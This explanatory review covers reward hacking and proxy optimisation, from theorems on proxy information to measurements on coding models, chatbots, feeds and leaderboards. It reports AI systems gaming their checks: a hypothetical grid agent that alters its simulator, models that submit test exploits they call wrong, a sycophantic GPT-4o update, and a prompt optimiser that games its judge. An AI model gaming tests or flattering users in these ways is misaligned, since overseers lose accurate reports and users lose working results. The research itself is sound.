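The designer's true reward r* gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer cannot write it down in full, so the agent receives a proxy r̂. The *mutual information* I(r*; r̂) measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. If the designer sends a fixed-length message, such as a compressed set of preference labels, it must be at least that many bits long. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

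Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best expected result when a fully capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's. A superintelligent robot that pursued an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition. The argument concerns cases where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V† between the two.

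The main theorem states that if the agent's expected result is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V†, V̄ + σ/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues an unrelated goal, and

D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these averages.

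A simplified version shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, with a value of 1, and the rest are worth 0. The outcomes are divided at random into a million equal groups, and only one group is attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. For this outcome to be safe half the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in about half the groups. That takes about 4 bits per group, so the proxy must convey about 4 million bits. A less capable agent that acted at random could be safe without any of this information.

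Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger for a real system. An outcome for a coding agent is a whole history of requests, data and test logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular history is unlikely to be attainable, so the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them.

Those figures are illustrations, and the bound is very sensitive to them. With V† at one half, D reaches a terabyte only if V̄ + σ/2 is smaller than about 1 in 2^(16 trillion). That sum could conceivably be so small if almost every possible history is worthless, but nobody has measured it for a real system.

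### The power grid

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid stays as valuable as it is now under human management. If it acts at random, it may cause small problems, but it probably can't write a change the staff would accept.

Now suppose a highly capable agent is rewarded for having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Both parts of the proxy improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

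The utility could forbid changes to the simulator once someone noticed the problem. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually rule out a particular failure after identifying it. But they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, and that a more capable agent can reach more of them.

### A limited optimiser can still be useful

The same paper proves that some optimisation can help even when the proxy conveys very little information. Marklund and colleagues start with the policies that do best without information, choosing among them at random. The agent then maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from that starting point. A larger λ means more optimisation pressure. For any limit on how much information the proxy conveys, however small, there is a proxy within the limit and a positive λ that give an expected value above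 V₀. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. They call this result *Goldilocks' law*.

The proof uses a proxy equal to ηr* plus independent normal noise, where r* is the true value. When η is small, the proxy carries little information about r*. As the optimisation pressure λ increases from zero, the expected true value initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a little pressure must help.

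Goldilocks' law guarantees a gain, but the gain may be small. With η = 0.01 and a variance of 0.04, the expected true value initially rises by only 0.0004 per unit of λ. If running the agent costs more than the gain is worth, it is still best not to use it. The law also doesn't guarantee that every weak proxy will help, and a developer can't work out from it which λ to choose.

### How strong are the theorem's assumptions?

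The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, an agent that learned one blackout was bad would learn nothing about the value of another that lasted a minute longer. But reward models are useful because they generalise between similar cases.

Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same value, and the values of different clusters are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p now refers to reaching any outcome in a cluster. They argue that p would remain very small, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments.

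That argument is weaker for broad clusters. "The grid keeps running and nobody is hurt" covers a vast number of histories, and a capable agent could probably reach at least one of them in almost any environment. Since p refers to the easiest cluster to reach, one such cluster is enough to bring p close to 1. In the simplified example, the requirement would then fall from 4 million bits to 4 bits. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how well a learned reward generalises to the strange outcomes that only a very capable agent can reach.

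The agent in the theorem also knows its environment perfectly and maximises a proxy that never changes. Developers usually stop reinforcement learning early and deploy a model with fixed parameters. As Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, such a model does not explicitly maximise a reward once deployed, and researchers still need to establish when it might behave as if it did. A designer who can give feedback during deployment, or answer the agent's questions about doubtful outcomes, does not have to convey everything at the start.

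Other researchers do not yet seem to have published a reply to the theorem, but *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a related result for a finite set of possible states, none of which people regard as perfect. If the agent may misjudge the value of even one state, some permitted set of values will lead to the worst state as optimising power grows without limit.

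In their railway example, an agent controls two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent has the same values, except that it values the crash at 1. It chooses each setting with probability proportional to e^(k × the agent's value for that setting), so a higher k means a more powerful agent. The average human value falls with every increase in k, from 0.50 at k = 0 to 0.26 at k = 10 and under 0.01 at k = 50.

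The result shows that a disastrous error is possible, but not that it is likely. If the agent misjudged one of the four settings at random and gave it a random value between 0 and 1, the agent would rank the crash highest only one time in 40. Cross and colleagues' result also covers proxies that respond to everything people value, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers proxies that leave something out entirely.

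### What counts as a catastrophe?

In November 2026, Marklund and colleagues replaced both of their baselines in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. The new zero point is the *baseline value*, V∅, which is the value obtained if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as before. This is a better zero point than the value of random actions, because random actions do great damage in some environments.

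The other new reference is the *orthogonal value*, V⊥. It is the value of a history that is unrelated to people's preferences and follows the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. The March paper instead used the result of a capable agent pursuing an unrelated goal. Marklund and colleagues now consider that problematic because it makes the definition of catastrophe depend on a guess about what such an agent would do.

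A result V is *η-catastrophic* if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

Here η is the fraction of the distance from V∅ down to V⊥ that the result has fallen, so it runs from 0 to 1. It is unrelated to the η in the proof of Goldilocks' law. In one example, a person gradually moves towards a favourite spot on a 48 by 48 grid. The baseline value, V∅, is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the person's good starting position and 3.7 from expected improvement. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is zero. An agent that brings the result down to 3.9 is therefore 0.5-catastrophic, while one that brings it down to 7.7 has done only slight damage.

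A more intuitive example is a player of the computer game Minecraft who spends a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 materials. Filling every cell with a random material would destroy the city. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no program as short as the one describing this random world could describe a worthwhile city. Their scale measures how much an agent undoes of what people have built, so it distinguishes a disaster from an imperfect result.

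The new definition also exposes a problem with the March theorem, which assumes that the designer's preferences are independent of which outcomes can be reached. The November paper points out that the present state of the world reflects those preferences, because people have shaped it and evolved in it. Every future an agent can reach begins from that state, so the assumption can at best be approximately true.

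### Measurements on recent models

One of Gao and colleagues' two policies was five times the size of the other, but both had almost the same turning point in nats. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites this finding to support its choice of policy model, but later experiments have given mixed results.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs, using a test suite with deliberate weaknesses. One trick that passed was to return an object that compares as equal to anything. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and at most 10% on the complete ones. The hack rate reached 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. In the 14-billion-parameter run, the score on the complete tests peaked at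 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the score on the flawed tests rose to 86%. The smallest model might also have learned the tricks with more training, so the difference could partly be in how quickly the models learn them.

Understanding the aim better did not stop these models from hacking, because training rewarded passing the tests. Their ability to judge whether a program was correct improved before hacking became common. By step 140, the model in one example wrote "This is not solving the problem" about its own trick, then submitted it because the tests would accept it.

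Larger models do better on other measurements. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping separately, and a hidden test would use both in one query. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with more general knowledge passed more of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues infer that stronger models are better at working out what the tests are meant to check.

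The gap between visible and hidden scores also reflects incompetence, since a weak model may be unable to make the features work together. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that a stronger model is less likely to exploit a test, though a user who relies on the visible tests loses out either way. The gap never reached zero, and with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods.

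More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse. The 90th-percentile gap also grew with task length, by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. If developers give stronger models longer tasks, the typical gap could grow even as it shrinks on any given task.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports less hacking in larger models, here ones that handle both images and text. Combining a larger model with a better reward reduced hacking the most, but a model with 32 billion parameters still had a hacking rate of 11.9% with the best reward design and clean data.

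Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments give some support to both views. Under the reasoning judge, the largest policy declined soonest but also reached the highest peak, so it is the best choice only for a developer who can identify the peak and stop there. With a judge that gave only its verdict, larger policies scored higher. Raychev and colleagues warn against treating any of these results as a causal effect of size.

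### What would settle the dispute?

Comparing finished models from different companies cannot show whether a more capable optimiser does more damage with the same proxy, because the models differ in much more than capability. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models on tool-use tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training, had one of the lowest, at 0.6%, but only R1-Zero's later training consisted mainly of reinforcement learning. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of safety evaluations, declines to draw any general conclusion about size from comparisons between models.

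A cleaner experiment would train several sizes of one model family against the same fixed proxy, with several runs of each size, and measure true value independently throughout training. If capability makes a proxy more dangerous, larger models should end further below the true value achieved without a model, or fall below it sooner. If better understanding protects against misuse of the proxy, larger models should achieve more true value than smaller ones, even at the same high proxy score. The experiment should report true value both at its peak and at the end of training, since different model sizes can do best on each.

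Thaman found that simple protections, such as hiding the grader's files, cut exploits by 88% without reducing success on the tasks. When Beigi and colleagues blocked some tricks and kept training, their models exploited other weaknesses instead. Rewarding the models for passing the complete tests suppressed the hacking, but it soon returned when training went back to the flawed reward. Patching loopholes will become less effective as models improve if larger models find new exploits faster, but more effective if they return to honest solutions more readily.

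Developers could test the account of the danger in Marklund and colleagues' theorem by fixing a safety threshold and measuring how many preference labels a proxy needs to keep increasingly capable agents above it. A steep rise in the number of labels would support that account, while a roughly constant number would suggest that learned rewards generalise much better than the theorem assumes.

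## What happens when the optimised score is a live product metric?

Most of the experiments above kept the questions and the evaluator fixed while the model changed. A company that optimises a metric from a running product, such as clicks, ratings or time spent, has less control because users change their behaviour in response to the product. On a social network, for example, people learn which posts the ranking favours and write more of them, so the next batch of data partly reflects the last change to the ranking.

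Some effects also appear too late for a short trial to detect. Suppose a change immediately raises each user's clicks by 3% but makes an extra 0.5% of users leave every month. A two-week trial will show nearly the whole gain, yet after six months total clicks are back where they started. Some companies therefore run much longer experiments, for instance on advertising.

A release also reaches everyone at once. If an update seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 90% chance of harming nobody. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, the same update would harm about 5,000.

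### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later and published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and testing in more detail.

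OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

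Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.3 higher on user feedback. If user feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer gets the higher combined score when w exceeds 0.4. Starting from a weight of 0.2, two changes that each add 0.15 would both pass if tested separately, because each raises the weight only to 0.35. Together they raise it to 0.5, and training begins to reward flattery.

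OpenAI's tests before the release had mixed results. The model generally did well on fixed test questions. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because the trial users had reacted well, a decision it later described as wrong.

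The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because its metrics included the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the reward also used. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that counts those ratings.

Two days after completing the release, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version in full the next day. It then changed its release process so that problems with personality, deception or reliability can block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for some releases. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight and let users choose among several default personalities.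 In October 2026, *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from PCWPlus, described OpenAI's continuing efforts to make ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

OpenAI judged that the true objective had fallen below its previous level while users' ratings looked good, which is an actual loss in Neth's terms. But OpenAI did not report the size of the fall in its accounts, and the update changed several things at once, so we can't tell from them where the turning point was or how much of the harm came from the new feedback signal.

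### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social networks have optimised live metrics for much longer. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply, repost or linger for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with a list of the latest posts from accounts each user followed.

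Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users and recorded the first ten posts they would have seen under each of the two rankings. Participants then rated both sets of posts, mixed together in random order. Because everyone rated both sets instead of being assigned to one feed, differences between people could not explain the results. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

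| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with latest posts, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such posts: all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts: political posts only | −0.18 |

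Twitter's internal experiments found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. If the goal is to show people what they say they want, the ranking did very slightly better overall but worse on political posts, a loss that doesn't show in the overall average. The ranking also promoted hostility, which may affect people who never see the feed.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten posts that each participant most wanted to see. It was bound to do well on stated preference because they had used those ratings to choose the posts. It also contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, but mainly because it showed fewer posts from the participant's political opponents. It removed hostility towards the participant's own side and left hostility towards the other side about the same. A feed ranked by stated preference could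 therefore reinforce the views people already hold.

The researchers reduced this drawback by breaking ties between equally rated posts in favour of the one without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more posts from their own side. However, the researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them from the engagement ranking. A platform with a much larger pool might find civil posts from opponents that readers would welcome.

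The study also covers a single moment, so it leaves out most of what users do in response. If writers have already learned to produce angry posts because the ranking rewards them, the list of latest posts will contain more anger too, and the comparison will understate the ranking's effect. But the changes in readers' feelings may not last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

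Later research compared feeds with people's values. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a survey of 715 X users about 19 basic values. X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. Stanford University also says the feed drifts further from people's values as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour, but comparing two feeds at one time cannot show such a trend. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values their feed should favour. The resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking, so engagement predicted the order these users had asked for no better than chance.

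### Choosing the best of many leaderboard scores

AI companies also compete on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The organisers turn the votes into scores on a scale like the one used in chess. A model with an 11-point lead over another wins about 51.6% of the votes between them, and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

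*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of a model on the Arena and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, so the published score is subject to the optimizer's curse.

To test this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A 17-point gap is unsurprising when the margins of error are about 21 points. But a company that could publish only its highest score would gain about 6 points on average by entering two identical copies, and just over 20 points by entering 27. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

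Arena, the organiser, replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but selective publication lets a company benefit from chance differences. Arena had said earlier on social media that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The technology blogger Simon Willison objected that this did not address companies testing dozens of versions and keeping the highest-scoring one.

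The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated it and reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. If the old votes stay in the average, an equal number of new ones halves the excess.

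Collecting fresh votes removes the part of a version's lead that came from luck, but not the part that came from a real preference among Arena voters. Arena regards finding a company's best version as a proper use of the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues worry that the version that wins on the Arena may be no better elsewhere. They trained three copies of a model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data coming from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, the copies' win rates against another model were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

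Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's, but that correlation may weaken once developers train for the test. MMLU measures only one kind of ability. The experiment therefore shows only a large gain on ArenaHard and no gain on MMLU.

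A company can raise its score without improving on the true objective by publishing the luckier of two identical copies of a model. Choosing among versions that differ can improve the model, though usually by less than the score suggests. Both practices make the leaderboard a less reliable guide for people choosing a model. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters models on the Arena.

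Arena said that its published policy had allowed private testing since March 2024 and that any company could take part, subject to capacity. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score permanently. Arena instead planned that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

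### A prompt written for the judge

Companies can also improve a system by rewriting its prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives with every task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of doing this automatically in working systems, mainly ones that review contracts. One AI model reviewed the documents, a second scored the results, and a third rewrote the first model's instructions to raise the score.

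Part of the score depended on whether the reviewing model's explanation of a problem matched a human reviewer's. The judge heavily weighted certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those terms, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The true objective, the reviewing model's precision in finding defects, did not improve.

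The exact size of the jump is uncertain. Wahi used sets of 9 to 100 test cases and ran each test once. The two rates probably cover different numbers of cases, because no set is the right size to produce both percentages. A rate of 23.1%, for example, would come from 3 passes in 13.

In two other incidents the system got worse. A data import fault had marked some clauses as acceptable when human reviewers had rejected them. One contract lacked required tax clauses, and the reviewing model correctly flagged this, but its answer was scored as wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

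In the other incident, the optimiser replaced the scoring guide of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5 with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's answers, so it entered a 3 for every rating. Because 3 was closer to the usual reference ratings than the judge's own scores had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the automatic check accepted the change as an improvement.

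### Weights, selection and prompts compared

A company can raise the same score by training a model's weights, selecting among its answers or rewriting its prompt. A bad instruction in the prompt affects every later answer, but people can read it and remove it. The effects of training are harder to find by inspecting the weights. Selection leaves the model unchanged but can make a rare mistake common among the answers users see.

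Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses a small example to show that which of the three is safest depends on the proxy. In the example, a system can give five answers, whose average true value at the start is 0.31.

| Answer | Starting probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
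| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare answers, d and e, while proxy B overrates the most common one, a. Wahi represents training by the policy that maximises the proxy score minus a KL penalty, with a weight β as low as 0.05, and selection by best-of-n with up to 4,096 draws. For prompts, Wahi lets probability shift only along one fixed scale from a to e, up to a limit.

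| Method | Proxy A: highest true value | Proxy A: true value at full pressure | Proxy B: true value at full pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompts | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, selection does best at eight draws and falls below its starting level at 87 draws, when it begins to find answer e too often. The restricted prompt can't concentrate on e, so it avoids most of the loss. Proxy B's error is in an answer the system already gives half the time, and the restriction helps little. Selecting from just two draws lowers the true value to 0.18.

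The figures at full pressure depend on the limits that Wahi chose, and real prompts may not behave like this stand-in. But the example does show that moving further from the starting policy isn't always more dangerous, because the danger depends on whether a method moves towards answers that the proxy overrates.

Distance can still put a ceiling on the damage. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, moving d nats from the starting policy can change the average proxy gap by at most

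M√(d/2).

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far the average of a bounded quantity can differ between two policies. With M = 1 and a distance of 0.02 nats, the gap can change by at most 0.1, whichever method the company uses. This limit does not apply to the policies Kwa and colleagues describe, which get enormous rewards at almost no distance, because their rewards have no upper limit. A cap on the number of edits to a prompt gives no such guarantee, since one short instruction can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

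### More code than software

A metric can also rise much faster than the result people care about, without harming that result. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how adopting AI tools affected more than 100,000 software developers. The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the current year might have been using it privately.

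| Measure | Increase with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (recorded sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The first and last rows cover slightly different tools. Eastwood's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, explains that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software. Without them, commits rose by 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30% for releases.

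Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean not at all. For a single stage, suppose that code X and human effort H both start at 1 and have equal weight. Output is then

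Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. Each further gain in coding speed therefore adds less output unless review and release also speed up.

If the true objective is finished software, this is dilution rather than harm, because releases rose, but by much less than commits. A manager who used commits to forecast releases would expect far too many, but the tools could still be worth buying if 30% more releases are worth more than the price of the tools and the extra review time.

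The gain is less certain when the goal is software that people use. The number of new apps grew in three of four large app marketplaces and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or people need more time to find them. The figures cover whole marketplaces rather than matched developers, and they exclude software that companies build for their own use.

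## How can net value be measured when only the proxy is cheap?

People usually optimise a proxy because it is easier to measure than the true objective. A program can count commits in a second, for example, but someone has to use the software to find out whether it is any good. A team can compute the proxy score for every output, but can check the true objective on only a small sample. That sample is often enough to decide when to stop optimising, provided the team draws it at random and knows how large a further gain must be to justify continuing.

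### A procedure

1. Write down the true objective and choose a unit for it, such as dollars or hours of staff time. Convert every cost and benefit into that unit, including the harm from wrong answers.
2. List what it costs to go one stage further, including compute, labour, extra checking and side effects. Leave out money already spent.
3. Save checkpoints (copies of the system) at several levels of pressure, including the starting point. For best-of-n, use several values of n.
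4. Draw a random sample of the inputs that the system will meet in use and run every checkpoint on all of them. Have an independent method score the outputs in mixed order, without showing the graders which checkpoint each came from.
5. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, estimate the change in the true objective and a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the real change in about 95 out of 100 such samples.
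6. Continue while the expected gain from the next stage exceeds its cost.
7. Score the chosen checkpoint again on fresh inputs, because it may have come out on top partly by luck.

The gain from the latest stage is only a forecast of the gain from the next. If gains have been shrinking, the forecast is probably too high, so a stage that produced no net gain is a good reason to stop.

Wahi recommends reporting the proxy score and the independent measure separately, and comparing the gap between them with the gap before optimisation. Without that comparison, a team could mistake a judge that was always generous for one the system has learned to exploit.

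### A worked example

Suppose a company is training a model to answer 100,000 customer questions, and each correct answer saves $1 of staff time. Each percentage point of success rate is then worth $1,000. Every 100 training steps cost $2,000, so they have to raise the success rate by two points to pay for themselves. Staff grade answers to the same 1,000 questions at each checkpoint.

| Training steps | Proxy score | Correct answers | Newly right / newly wrong | Change in success rate, in points (95% interval) | Gain minus cost of the stage |
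|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 410 | – | – | – |
| 100 | 71% | 480 | 130 / 60 | +7.0 (4.3 to 9.7) | +$5,000 |
| 200 | 78% | 510 | 90 / 60 | +3.0 (0.6 to 5.4) | +$1,000 |
| 300 | 83% | 520 | 65 / 55 | +1.0 (−1.1 to 3.1) | −$1,000 |
| 400 | 87% | 500 | 45 / 65 | −2.0 (−4.1 to 0.1) | −$4,000 |

If b of the n questions go from wrong to right and c go from right to wrong, the success rate changes by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

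√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

A company that measures as it trains will reach step 300, find that the last stage added only one point, and stop. It has already paid for that stage, so it should use the step-300 model, which is probably still the best it has. If it had known the curve in advance, it would have stopped at step 200.

The interval for the stage to step 400 just includes zero, so 1,000 questions are not quite enough to establish that the success rate fell. But the whole interval lies below the break-even gain of two points, so the company can be confident that the stage was not worth its cost. Showing this takes only about a quarter as many labels as showing that the stage did harm, because a drop of two points is twice as far from the break-even gain as from zero, and the number of labels needed falls with the square of that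 distance.

### How many labels does a two-point fall need?

If a team grades a separate random sample at each checkpoint, the number of labels per checkpoint is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 keeps the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 50% to 48%, n is about 9,800, or 19,600 labels for the two checkpoints. With only 400 labels for each, the margin of error on the difference is 6.9 points, more than three times the fall itself. A fall of ten points needs only about 390 labels per checkpoint.

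Using the same questions at both checkpoints reduces the number of labels needed, because most answers stay right or stay wrong. If 6% of questions become wrong and 4% become right, about 1,950 questions, or 3,900 labels, are enough to detect the two-point fall. The reduction is smaller when training changes more answers. If 30% of questions switch either way, detecting the same fall takes about 5,900 questions.

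The proxy score can further reduce the number of labels needed. The team scores a large pool of outputs with the proxy, labels a random few, and uses those to estimate how true value varies with the proxy score. It can then correct its estimate of average true value if the labelled outputs have unusually high or low proxy scores. If the correlation between proxy and true value is ρ, this multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ². For the same precision, a correlation of 0.7 therefore cuts the number of labels by about half, and a correlation of 0.3 cuts it by only 9%. The team has to re-estimate the relationship at each checkpoint. Since optimisation often weakens the correlation, the saving may shrink as the turning point approaches.

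### Choosing an independent measure

A measure of net value is useful only if its errors differ from the proxy's. Suppose true value falls by two points during optimisation, but the proxy's error rises by twelve, so the proxy goes up by ten. If a supposedly independent measure shares a quarter of that error, it will go up by one point and hide the fall. Collecting more labels won't reveal the problem, because they all contain the same bias.

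| Measure | Main advantage | How it can share the proxy's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Blind expert review | Experts can notice faults that nobody listed in advance | Experts may also favour long, confident or well-formatted answers |
| Hidden tests | Cheap to repeat once someone has written them | Their writers may overlook the same requirements as the writers of the visible tests |
| Stronger reward model | Can score thousands of outputs | It may have learned from similar preference data |
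| Later outcomes | Usually closest to what people want | An outcome such as repeat visits may reward the same habits as the proxy |

RAND, a research organisation, notes that expert grading is slow and expensive, which is why so many teams use AI judges instead. It also notes that AI judges can be biased and often disagree with experts in specialised fields. Experiments that score results with a gold reward model have the same weakness.

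Even cheaper methods exist for some narrow questions. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small detector to recognise programming agents that had exploited their tests. They estimate that a large AI judge costs about a cent per run, and their detector about a ten-thousandth of that. When both were set to raise false alarms on 5% of honest runs, the detector caught 83% of the exploits and the judge 71%. But when they removed the agents' written reasoning, the detector caught only 9%. It depended heavily on what agents wrote about their actions, so training that changed how agents write could make it useless without reducing the cheating.

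### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) directly compares hidden tests with full review. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, took 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had each taken people between 20 minutes and four hours, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests the original programmers had written. It passed those tests on 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

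METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found that none could be merged into the projects' code without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the hidden tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the hidden tests had missed.

None of the four patches (proposed code changes) was acceptable, but a sample this small is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 50%. These projects also have unusually strict standards, and METR used a basic agent without much tuning.

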